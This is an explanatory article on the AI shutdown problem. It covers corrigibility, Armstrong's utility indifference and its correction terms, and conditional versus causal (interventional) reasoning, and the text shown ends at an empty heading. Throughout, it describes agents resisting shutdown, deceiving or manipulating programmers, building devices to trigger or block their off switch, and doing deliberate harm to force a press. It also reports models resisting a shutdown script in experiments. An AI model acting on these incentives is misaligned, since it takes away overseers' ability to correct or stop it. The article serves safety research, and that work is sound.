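# Maximizing the normal utility function as if shutdown could never occur

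## The shutdown problem and the demand that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does useful work. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set it out in a small formal model in *Corrigibility*. They treated the button as a simplified case of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let its makers correct it, and not as a device they expected anyone to install. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, restates the demands and calls an agent useful if it meets the last one. Developers need an agent that meets all of them because, as Thornley notes, if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, some developers may build useful agents that don't accept it.

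Making the agent useful is harder than it sounds, because it has to start work before it knows whether anyone will press the shutdown button. A plan that is excellent if nobody presses it may be poor if somebody does.

### Expected utility and conditional expectation

The formal work on this problem mostly describes the agent as an expected utility maximizer. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act:

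EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it, the walk is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

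A conditional expectation is the same sort of average, computed only over the cases in which some event happens, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Given that it does not rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 and taking it is worth 5. This reverses the earlier ranking, so a walker who went by these conditional values would leave the umbrella at home on a day when rain is more likely than not. The overall expectation equals the expectation given the event times the event's probability, plus the expectation given its absence times the probability of its absence.

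For an agent with a single utility function, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act is best. It therefore makes no difference whether the best outcome scores 10 or 10,000. But when a designer combines two utility functions, rescaling or shifting one of them can change which act is best.

### Why shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal

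Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, would resist attempts to turn it off. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. Stuart Russell's version, which Thornley quotes, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. In an example from Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that makes paperclips resists because it expects fewer paperclips if someone switches it off.

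In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one such aim, provided that the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could help advance it by surviving. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes the thesis, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

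Programmers cannot solve this problem by writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code. Arbital explains that if the agent still searches for ways to make paperclips, understands what the routine does, and can edit its own code, it will find that deleting the routine helps it make paperclips. The willingness to shut down therefore has to be part of the agent's goal.

The claim about "almost any goal" is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that something would help an agent reach a goal, and that the agent will pursue that thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he has other goals too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examined agents with randomly selected desires and found biases towards certain choices, including those that leave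 less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires, but such biases are weaker than a near-universal drive.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences will take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. The paper compares this to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on the pavement but drops it when asked. Soares and colleagues had considered a related idea, an agent uncertain about its own goals, and thought it insufficient. Suppose that programmers tell an agent to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve, and count on being able to voice their dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Learning from humans can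 correct the agent only if the programmers got the rule for learning right, and the mistake may be in that rule.

Experiments so far are suggestive at most. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply, so the resistance looks at least partly like confusion about the task.

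The formal model assumes the hard case, in which the agent has one utility function and no other scruples, so none of this needs to be settled first. Any restraint the agent shows has to come from that function.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set. It then makes one observation, o, which reveals whether the programmers have pressed the button and possibly other things. Finally, it takes a second action, a2. The probability of observing o after taking a1 is p(o; a1). The dependence on a1 is important because some first actions make a press more likely and others make it less likely.

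A utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores complete sequences, and the agent reasons backwards. For every combination of first action and observation, it works out which second action would score highest. It then takes the first action with the highest expected score, given that it will later choose those second actions, including the one it would choose after a button press.

The programmers build U from two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt to write down what they want done. It may contain mistakes, which is why there is a shutdown button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a good U_S, though they admit this is unrealistic. An agent in the middle of a construction project might endanger bystanders if it let go of its heavy machinery at once, but if it dismantled what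 it had built, parts of the agent could keep running for days.

The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press by other means.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents (programs or machines that act on its behalf) and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
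5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

A machine that sat idle from the start would satisfy the first four requirements. Only the fifth, the usefulness requirement, gives anyone a reason to build the agent.

This demand is also the vaguest. Its meaning is fairly clear once the agent has observed whether the button was pressed. If it wasn't, the agent should take whichever second action does best under U_N. But the agent chooses its first action while a press is still possible, perhaps even likely, and "otherwise" does not specify how that possibility should count. The agent could plan as though it will certainly keep running, or it could discount long projects that a shutdown would cut short. Soares and colleagues claim only that their main proposal meets the fifth desideratum "for an appropriate interpretation", and they see a tension between the fourth and fifth desiderata. Thornley's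 wording, that the agent should "otherwise pursue goals competently", is ambiguous in the same way.

Later work has interpreted this demand in different ways. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid-shaped test worlds. They scored usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the best possible total for an episode of the same length. An agent can therefore get a perfect score while passing up an easy chance to prolong the episode, however many coins it could have collected in the extra time. Thorstad thinks this allows too much loss of competence.

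### Why joining the two functions fails

The obvious construction uses U_N when the button is not pressed and U_S when it is. In the simplest version, the agent observes only whether the button has been pressed, and U_S equals a fixed value c if the agent then shuts down and a smaller value if it does not. The agent will shut down after a press, as the first desideratum requires. Changing c would not affect the preferences U_S represents on its own, but once U_S is combined with U_N, c determines which of the two cases the agent prefers to be in.

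Some illustrative numbers make the difficulty concrete. Let the default action be worth 10 without a press, and let it carry a press probability of 0.5. A manipulative alternative, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking access to the button, costs some effort and is worth 9 without a press, but it lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

Default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

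Manipulation: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Manipulation has the higher expected utility whenever c is below 7.75. Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues establishes that such a threshold always exists for an action that lowers U_N and makes a press less likely. Their formula multiplies the loss in U_N (1) by the default action's probability of no press (0.5), divides by the increase in that probability from manipulation (0.4), and subtracts the result from the manipulative action's value without a press (9). This gives 9 − 1.25 = 7.75.

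Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. An action might also be worth 9 without a press but raise the probability of a press to 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9c, which exceeds the default's once c, the utility of shutdown, is above 10.25. If c is 20, the agent's expected utility is 15 from the default and 18.9 from trying to cause its own shutdown.

| Shutdown payoff c | Default | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely | Best action |
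|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Make a press less likely |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | 7.875 | Tie |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Make a press more likely |

An action can meet the conditions in the theorems without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands, and this might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the shutdown button. The theorems require only that some bad actions meet the conditions.

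Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that seeks shutdown is no safer than one that resists it, because if it cannot reach the button, its best plan may be to do deliberate harm until the programmers press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) nevertheless explores building an agent that seeks shutdown. Shutdown would be the agent's primary goal, with useful work as a secondary objective, or it would be the promised reward for doing the work. A weak agent would then do the work, and a very capable one would switch itself off. The proposal has its own hazards, including an agent that destroys the world in the course of shutting down and one that first launches other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

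In the example, shutdown payoffs between 7.75 and 10.25 keep the agent on the default action. For this simple case, Soares and colleagues suggest setting the payoff c equal to the highest U_N available without a press, here 10, so that the agent has as much to gain with a press as without one. The safe range narrows as the value of the manipulative actions approaches that of the default action. If the two manipulative actions were worth 9.99 instead of 9, c would have to lie between 9.9775 and 10.0025. The right value is also hard to set in advance, because the programmers may not know how much U_N the agent can expect when they build it, and that amount changes as the agent learns and acts. If the agent wins a lottery that makes everything it could do without a press worth 20 more, a shutdown payoff of 10 becomes far too low, and the agent again has reason to prevent a press. This problem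 motivates utility indifference, which replaces the fixed payoff with a correction term computed separately for each first action.

The difficulty arises even for agents that do not maximize expected utility. Thornley proves, from weaker conditions on preference and foresight, that an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Such preferences are hard to avoid in a useful agent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If its preferences are also complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

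The same numbers show how much hangs on the reading of the fifth desideratum. Suppose that U_N itself gives a world with a shutdown the value 0. Averaged over both cases, the default action then has an expected U_N of 5 and the action that blocks the button has 8.1, so an agent told to maximize its plain expected U_N would block the button and violate the second desideratum. Looking only at the case without a press, the default wins by 10 to 9. A designer who asks for a useful agent might have any of these quantities in mind:

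- Actual value, E[U_N; a]: the expected U_N of an action under the agent's true probabilities, counting the worlds in which it shuts down.
- Conditional value, E[U_N | no press; a]: the expected U_N of an action given that the agent observes no press.
- Interventional value, E[U_N | do(no press); a]: the expected U_N of an action if something outside the agent held the button unpressed and all else ran as usual.

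## How utility indifference makes an agent plan as if no one will press the button

Utility indifference began as a way to stop an agent from caring about its off switch. Almost as a by-product, its algebra also commits the agent to a rule for doing useful work, which is to maximize the conditional value.

### Armstrong's rescaled utility function

Stuart Armstrong, later a co-author of *Corrigibility*, proposed the method in a 2010 technical report, *Utility indifference*. Arbital calls it the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI that meant to misbehave would first take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosives without needing to understand the rest of its utility function,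 u.

In his set-up the detonator works through a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. X comes out as 1 with a high probability p, and the explosives then destroy the AI. Otherwise X comes out as 0 and the AI survives. Armstrong sorts the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group E have the same history up to X. Each group contains some worlds where X = 1, labelled E1, and some where X = 0, labelled E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average values of u in the two parts, weighted by probability. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in the worlds where X = 1. There it is:

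v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Suppose the X = 0 worlds in some group are worth 10 on average, and the X = 1 worlds are two equally likely worlds worth 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so the formula adds 8 to each, making them worth 11 and 9. The X = 1 worlds now also average 10, so the AI is indifferent between exploding and surviving, but it still values the better explosion 2 more than the other.

In general, the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which equals U(E0). The expected v of the whole group is therefore p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0), which equals U(E0) for any p. Armstrong also has to show that this remains true as the AI learns. Evidence that arrives before X can rule out only whole groups, because the worlds in a group are indistinguishable until X happens. The expected v of each remaining group still doesn't depend on p, so the AI has no reason to care what p is until X happens.

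Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* explains why he needed the groups. He first thought of applying a single correction to all the X = 1 worlds, but Nick Bostrom found a counterexample with four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. A single correction adds 1 to each X = 1 world, so that both sides average 1. Now the AI learns something that rules out the X = 0 world worth 0 and one of the X = 1 worlds. The remaining worlds are worth 2 if X = 0 and 1 if X = 1, so the AI again has a reason to interfere with the explosives. Correcting by history avoids this. If the AI could have learned that fact before X, the worlds fall into two groups, with a correction of 2 in one and 0 in the other, and the AI stays indifferent after learning it.

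Armstrong concedes that people probably couldn't sort worlds this finely, and that handing the job to the AI is potentially dangerous. But he shows that the sorting can start out coarse. An AI that cannot yet tell two histories apart can use one correction for both and refine it later without making its earlier totals wrong. People with only a rough grasp of the utility function can also check whether v has the same average with X = 1 as with X = 0, as it should, over any set of histories they can pick out.

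### Deriving the correction term

Soares and colleagues carried the idea over to their three-step model, with the press itself in place of X. The combined utility function U equals U_N if the agent observes no press and U_S + f(a1) if it observes one. They choose the correction term f so that, for every first action a1, the agent expects the same utility in both cases:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1]

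Once the agent has taken a1, f(a1) is a fixed number, so it can come out of the expectation. Rearranging gives:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first part is a bonus that gives the agent the normal utility it could have expected without a press, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so it also gains nothing by causing a press. When there are many actions and observations, the agent needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

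The definition looks circular. Both expectations depend on which second action the agent will take, the second action depends on U, and U contains f. But f(a1) does not vary with the second action. Adding the same number to every option leaves the best option where it was, so a designer can find the best second actions first and fill in f afterwards:

1. For each observation that includes a press, find the second action that scores highest under U_S.
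2. For each observation without a press, find the second action that scores highest under U_N.
3. Average these scores over the observations in each case, and subtract the press average from the no-press average to get f(a1).

The first step also proves that, after observing a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent maximizing U_S would (Theorem 3). If U_S gives 0 for a clean shutdown and −5 for carrying on, and the correction adds 10 to both, the agent compares 10 with 5 and still shuts down.

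Theorem 3 covers the agent's decision, which may not be enough to bring about a full shutdown. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes the two in its own model, because an earlier action may have created subagents that won't stop. Once the button is pressed, the agent does the best it can under U_S with whatever options its first action left open. By a later theorem in *Corrigibility*, it had no incentive to give up anything to keep good options open.

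To see how the agent ranks first actions, split its expected utility into the two cases:

E[U; a1] = P(no press; a1) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1))

Substituting the formula for f(a1) cancels the U_S terms in the last bracket and leaves E[U_N | no press; a1]. Both cases are now worth the same amount, and their probabilities sum to 1, so:

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

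This is the conditional value of a1. It follows directly that the agent prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher conditional value, which is Theorem 4. The expression no longer contains the probability of a press as a separate factor, or any term involving U_S.

### The earlier example with the correction added

In the previous section's example, the agent took the default action only when the fixed shutdown payoff c was between 7.75 and 10.25. With the correction term, it takes the default action for any value of c.

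| First action | Probability of a press | U_N without a press | Correction if c = 0 | Correction if c = 20 | Expected utility for either c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Make a press less likely | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | −11 | 9 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | −11 | 9 |

With c = 20, for instance, the agent that tries to get itself shut down expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (20 − 11) = 9. Replacing 0.9 with any other probability below 1 gives the same answer. The agent prefers the default however little utility it would lose by manipulating. If the manipulative actions were worth 9.99, the default would still be worth 0.01 more. The lottery win that made a fixed payoff obsolete doesn't change this preference either, because adding 20 to the utility of everything the agent can do without a press adds 20 to each correction.

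The agent avoids these manipulative actions only because they lower the conditional value of U_N. If an action changed the probability of a press but left the conditional value at exactly 10, the agent would be indifferent between that action and the default. If taking the button apart for its materials raised the conditional value to 10.1, the agent would do so. Armstrong mentions this possibility in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) and concludes that indifference must be combined with other, more active measures.

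Indifference to one way of being stopped also doesn't carry over to others. A reader of the blog post objected that an AI that ignored the explosives would still avoid alarming the guard, who might call the power plant or reach some other switch, so it would keep looking cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure it knew about. Armstrong replied that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which could give people some time, and that the explosives were perhaps not the best example.

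### What "as if" means

By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If the agent then observes no press, it chooses its second action exactly as a U_N-maximizer would.

The agent ranks its options as if no one will press the button, but this doesn't mean it expects to be left running. In the example, the agent would correctly put the probability of a press after the default action at 0.5. It also needs to predict what would happen after a press, since E[U_S | press; a1] is part of the correction. Once it sees a press, it changes its behavior.

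Armstrong deliberately chose utility indifference, which changes the agent's values but not its beliefs. In his 2015 paper, he considers giving the AI the false belief that nobody will ever push the button. He rejects the idea because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because planting a false belief in what may become a superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

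The difference matters even where the two methods lead to the same choices. The reader who objected about the guard had also suggested editing the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with, by setting the probability of every X = 1 world to zero and scaling up the rest. Armstrong agreed that this had the same effect, but he worried that an advanced AI would work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why. Since it would still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, it might then change the prior itself. He also had in mind uses in which the AI survives the event and would then find that something it considered impossible had happened. An agent that gave a press zero probability would have the same problem when somebody pressed the button, because Bayes' rule does not define what to believe after an event of probability zero.

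*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a related equivalence for events that the agent cannot influence. An agent that treats such an event as impossible behaves the same way as one that has accurate beliefs but receives a constant payoff c whenever the event happens. The second agent's expected utility is P(event) × c + P(no event) × E[U_N | no event; a1]. Neither probability depends on what the agent does, so only the last factor affects its ranking of actions. A fixed shutdown payoff has this form, but it failed in the previous section because the agent's first action changed the probability of a press. The correction term restores the equivalence when that happens.

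An agent can also act as if an event were impossible even if no one has edited its beliefs or its goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance" and gives Q-learning as an example. In Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, an agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It computes those estimates as though it will always act optimally later, so it effectively ignores the chance that someone will change its software.

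Outside the three-step model, "as if" is not always accurate, even as a description of behavior. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests a correction with the same two parts on a simulated agent that acts over many time steps. It warns that the agent does not believe that nobody will ever press the button. The agent's calculations include an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some corner cases this prediction affects what the agent does. It is more accurate to say that the agent plans on a counterfactual assumption of no press, but this description also fails in some corner cases.

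An agent that acts as if no press will come can lose much of its expected utility when a press is likely. Suppose that an agent can secure 10 units of U_N now or 12 by waiting, and that there is a 99% chance of a press before the wait is over. If the agent acts now, it keeps the 10 whatever happens. If it waits, its actual expected value is 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, but the value conditional on no press is 12, so the agent waits and will almost certainly end up with nothing. Armstrong proves a lemma that, in his own version of the method, the agent puts off acting whenever waiting would be better for an agent with unchanging goals, even if it knows that its goals are about to change. He intends this result, because an agent that hurried to finish before the change would be planning around it.

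This is why Soares and colleagues claim to meet the fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximize U_N, only "for an appropriate interpretation". Before the observation, the agent maximizes the conditional value, and the action that does this may not have the highest actual value. In the example, the agent takes the default action, although blocking the button has the higher actual value if U_N gives 0 to a world with a shutdown. "Otherwise" therefore has to mean something like "on the condition that no press occurs". Soares and colleagues add that even under this reading, the agent meets the desideratum in an undesirable way, because it can raise its conditional value by arranging for a press whenever things go badly.

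### Where the 2010 and 2015 versions differ

Armstrong's report computes a correction for every history up to X, while *Corrigibility* (2015) computes one for every first action. Nothing else happens between the first action and the observation in the three-step model, but the two corrections can still differ there, because the observation can include news besides the button press and the correction in *Corrigibility* averages over all of it.

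In a comment under the blog post, a reader imagined an agent that is indifferent to dying and buys a lottery ticket. The ticket gains 99 with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses 1, so it is worth 0 on average. The agent also arranges to die if it loses. Because it would then survive only in worlds where it has won, the reader concluded that the plan would be worth 99 to it. Armstrong replied that the agent can only arrange for the detonator to be triggered, and that by then it has already lost. The worlds where X then comes out as 1 and those where it comes out as 0 share a history that includes the losing ticket. The correction therefore makes dying worth as much as surviving with a losing ticket, so the agent gains nothing. The reader accepted this. An agent with the 2015 correction would go ahead with the plan, however, and Soares and colleagues give a similar example with a coin and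 a mechanical arm.

The versions also correct for different events. Armstrong's report recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly to keep p constant. His AI may be able to influence whether anyone sets off the detonator, but not how X comes out once someone has. His 2015 paper keeps an external chance event of this kind, a tiny probability that something blocks the shutdown signal. Soares and colleagues apply the correction to the press itself, which the agent's own actions can make more or less likely.

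That choice makes it easier to run into a division by zero. A conditional expectation is the probability-weighted utility of the no-press worlds divided by their total probability. If a first action makes a press certain, both numbers are 0 and the ratio is undefined. The action then has no correction term and no expected utility, so the agent cannot rank it. Pressing its own button would be such an action if the attempt were sure to succeed. An action that makes a press impossible is less of a problem, because the undefined term, E[U_S | press; a1], then matters only in a case with zero probability.

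Armstrong noticed the problem in 2010. If the AI worked out in advance that X could not be 0, it would have to correct the value of possible worlds using the value of impossible ones. This was his other reason for preferring a quantum event. His 2015 paper likewise keeps the chance of a blocked signal above zero, because setting it to zero might interfere with the AI's computation of counterfactuals.

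When a press is very likely but not certain, the ratio exists but depends on very few worlds. If the default action led to a press with a probability of 0.999999, the agent would judge that action only by the one world in a million without a press. Armstrong could accept such odds because his rare worlds differ from the common ones only in the outcome of an outside chance event. Worlds in which the programmers unexpectedly leave the button alone may be unusual in other ways too. For example, an accident may have kept them from reaching it.

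## Assuming that no press occurs and assuming that no press could occur

An agent can assume in two different ways that nobody will press the shutdown button. It can assume that no press occurs, as if it had read a perfectly reliable forecast, and ask what else is probably true. Or it can assume that no press could occur, as if somebody had disconnected the button, and ask what would happen then. People usually have reasons for pressing a shutdown button or leaving it alone, so the forecast is evidence about many other things, whereas the disconnection is not evidence about any of them.

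Assuming that no press occurs gives the conditional value of an action, and assuming that no press could occur gives its interventional value. Utility indifference maximizes the conditional value. The two values are often equal, but when they differ, an agent that maximizes the conditional value can do very strange things.

### Conditioning and intervening

To condition on no press, the agent sets the probability of every world that contains a press to zero and divides the probability of each remaining world by the total probability of no press.

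A list of probabilities is not enough to describe an intervention. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) explains why with a barometer. A falling reading is a reason to expect a storm, unless the observer forced the needle down by hand. The event "the barometer reads x" is the same in both cases, so conditioning on it does not distinguish them. Pearl therefore writes do(X = x) for the act of setting X to x from outside.

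The definition of do() relies on a causal model. Each variable in the model has its own mechanism, a function that determines its value from its direct causes and some random disturbance. For example, air pressure determines the barometer reading and also affects the weather. The operation do(reading = x) replaces the mechanism for the reading with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism alone. The probabilities of air pressure and of a storm stay the same, because an intervention can change only the variable it sets and that variable's effects.

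Carey and Everitt define the operation in the same way for their model of the shutdown problem, where the human's instruction is a variable that normally depends on what the human has seen. The operation do(no press) replaces this dependence with a constant. The programmers still watch the agent and may still become alarmed. They may even push the button, but the agent never observes a press.

Writing k for a complete description of the direct causes of a press, such as the programmers' mood and how the work is going, the two values are:

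Conditional value = sum over k of P(k | no press; a) × E[U_N | no press, k; a]

Interventional value = sum over k of P(k; a) × E[U_N | no press, k; a]

The last factor is the same in both because, as Pearl shows, someone who knows an event and its direct causes learns nothing more from hearing whether the event happened by itself or somebody forced it. Only the weights differ, because conditioning gives extra weight to causes that make people leave the button alone, while intervening keeps the original weights. If some cause makes a press certain, that cause never occurs with an unpressed button, so the last factor is undefined. The agent then has to use the remaining mechanisms to work out what would have happened.

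Pearl compares do() with "imaging", an operation that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1976. Conditioning redistributes the probability of the excluded worlds among all the surviving worlds, in proportion to their existing probabilities. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded world to the surviving worlds most like it. Lewis's definition leaves almost entirely open which worlds those are, but a causal model specifies them. The nearest counterpart of a world with a press has the same causes, an unpressed button, and whatever consequences follow from that.

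### The coin and the mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues use a fair coin to show how conditioning goes wrong. U_N is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Watching has a conditional value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Its interventional value is also 5, since the coin is independent of the button. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the conditional value is 10. The interventional value is still 5, because the button is held in place, so the arm can't press it, and the coin still lands tails half the time. The actual value is also 5, so building the arm doesn't increase expected U_N, but an agent with the correction term builds it.

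The shift in probability is easier to see with a less reliable arm. Suppose that the arm works nine times out of ten when the coin lands tails, and that nobody else touches the button.

| World | True probability | Conditioning on no press | Under do(no press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Tails, no press | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Tails, press | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected U_N | 5 | 9.1 | 5 |

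Conditioning on no press divides the probabilities of the two remaining worlds by 0.55, so most of the excluded 0.45 goes to heads. Intervening to prevent a press moves all of the 0.45 to the other world where the coin landed tails.

The agent will even give up some U_N to build this useless arm. If building a fully reliable one reduces U_N by 4, the conditional value of building it is 6, which is still higher than that of watching, while the interventional value is 1.

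This is consistent with the proof in the previous section that the agent gives up no U_N to make a press more or less likely. The agent gives up U_N for the arm because the arm changes which worlds contain the press, and it would give up just as much if the overall probability of a press stayed the same.

The same reasoning can also lead the agent to prevent a press. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent removes it, because leaving it in place has a conditional value of 0 and removing it has a conditional value of 5. Soares and colleagues point out that these incentives violate their second and third desiderata, which rule out any incentive to prevent a press or to cause one.

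They also describe what the incentives could lead to outside the toy example. If the programmers would shut the agent down when it received very good news, as measured by U_N, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers. If the agent could not reach its own button, it might commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever a result disappointed it, so that somebody would press the button in exactly those cases.

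### A lottery ticket and a device

The good outcome can be extremely unlikely. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit of U_N and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 500,000. Buying it loses 0.5 on average. Now suppose the agent buys the ticket and also builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Given no press, the ticket must have won, so the plan's conditional value is 499,999. Its interventional value is −0.5, or slightly less if the device costs anything.

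The device doesn't have to be perfect. If it fails to press the button one time in a thousand, then in almost all the cases without a press, the ticket lost and the device failed. But the chance of having won, given no press, is still about one in a thousand, so the plan looks worth almost 500. Even a device that works only half the time brings the ticket close to breaking even.

Arbital describes a button used in this way as an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive". Its lottery example concerns an agent with no correction term, which gives a fixed weight of 0.75 to its expected normal utility given no press and 0.25 to its expected shutdown utility given a press. If the agent commits to pressing the button whenever the ticket loses, it acts as though the commitment gave the ticket a 75% chance of winning. The fault therefore lies in conditioning on the button, and replacing the correction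 term with fixed weights would not remove it.

### A risky project with attentive overseers

Ordinary oversight can produce the same error without any of these devices, so stopping the agent from tampering with its button would not always prevent it. For example, an agent might have to choose between two projects. The risky project has a 60% chance of success, and yields 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The safe project always yields 8. People press the button whenever a project fails, as they should.

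The risky project succeeds in every world without a press, so its conditional value is 10. Its interventional value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because holding the button unpressed doesn't stop the project from failing. The safe project is worth 8 on either reading, so conditioning selects the risky project and intervening selects the safe one. The agent that conditions hasn't built anything or deceived anyone, but it leaves the failures out of its calculation only because people would respond to them by pressing the button.

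More careful overseers make this error worse. If people press after a proportion q of failures and never after a success, the conditional value of the risky project is 6 / (1 − 0.4q):

| Share of failures that lead to a press | Conditional value | Interventional value | Project chosen by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | Safe |
| 50% | 7.5 | 6 | Safe |
| 62.5% | 8 | 6 | Tie |
| 90% | 9.4 | 6 | Risky |
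| 100% | 10 | 6 | Risky |

The agent makes the right choice when its overseers are inattentive, but it prefers the project that fails 40% of the time once they catch more than five in eight failures.

### When the two values agree

If people pressed the button at random, say 30% of the time after success and failure alike, the risky project would have a conditional value of 6, the same as its interventional value. Pearl gives a general test for when observing an event and forcing it have the same effect on something else. For the button, it goes as follows:

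1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and fix the agent's action.
2. Delete every arrow that leads out of the press.
3. Check whether any connection remains between the press and the things that U_N measures. If none does, the conditional and interventional values are equal.

The connections to look for are those that reach the press through its causes, which *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) calls "back-door paths". The press and U_N may share a cause, as when the coin both determines U_N and triggers the arm. Or something that U_N measures may trigger the press, as when people react to a failed project. The arrows out of the press don't matter, because both values leave out the loss of U_N from shutdown, even if it is large.

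The test holds the action fixed, so it doesn't matter whether the action affects both the press and U_N. In the previous section's table, the manipulative actions changed the probability of a press and lowered U_N from 10 to 9. But for any given action, U_N was the same in every world without a press, so the conditional and interventional values were equal and no problem appeared in the example.

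A real shutdown button would rarely pass this test, because programmers install one to press when they see something going wrong, and this creates a back-door path. A button that people pressed regardless of how the agent was doing would pass, but it would be of little use.

Designers can still make the two values agree by conditioning on some other event. Armstrong's 2010 report corrects for the outcome of a quantum measurement, which has no causes in common with coins, lottery tickets or alarmed guards. A post titled *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* similarly describes a hidden mechanism that has a very small probability of blocking the button, depending on a die roll. Averaging U_N over only the worlds where the mechanism blocks the button gives roughly the interventional value, because people in those worlds are as likely as ever to want to press the button.

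### Effective disbelief

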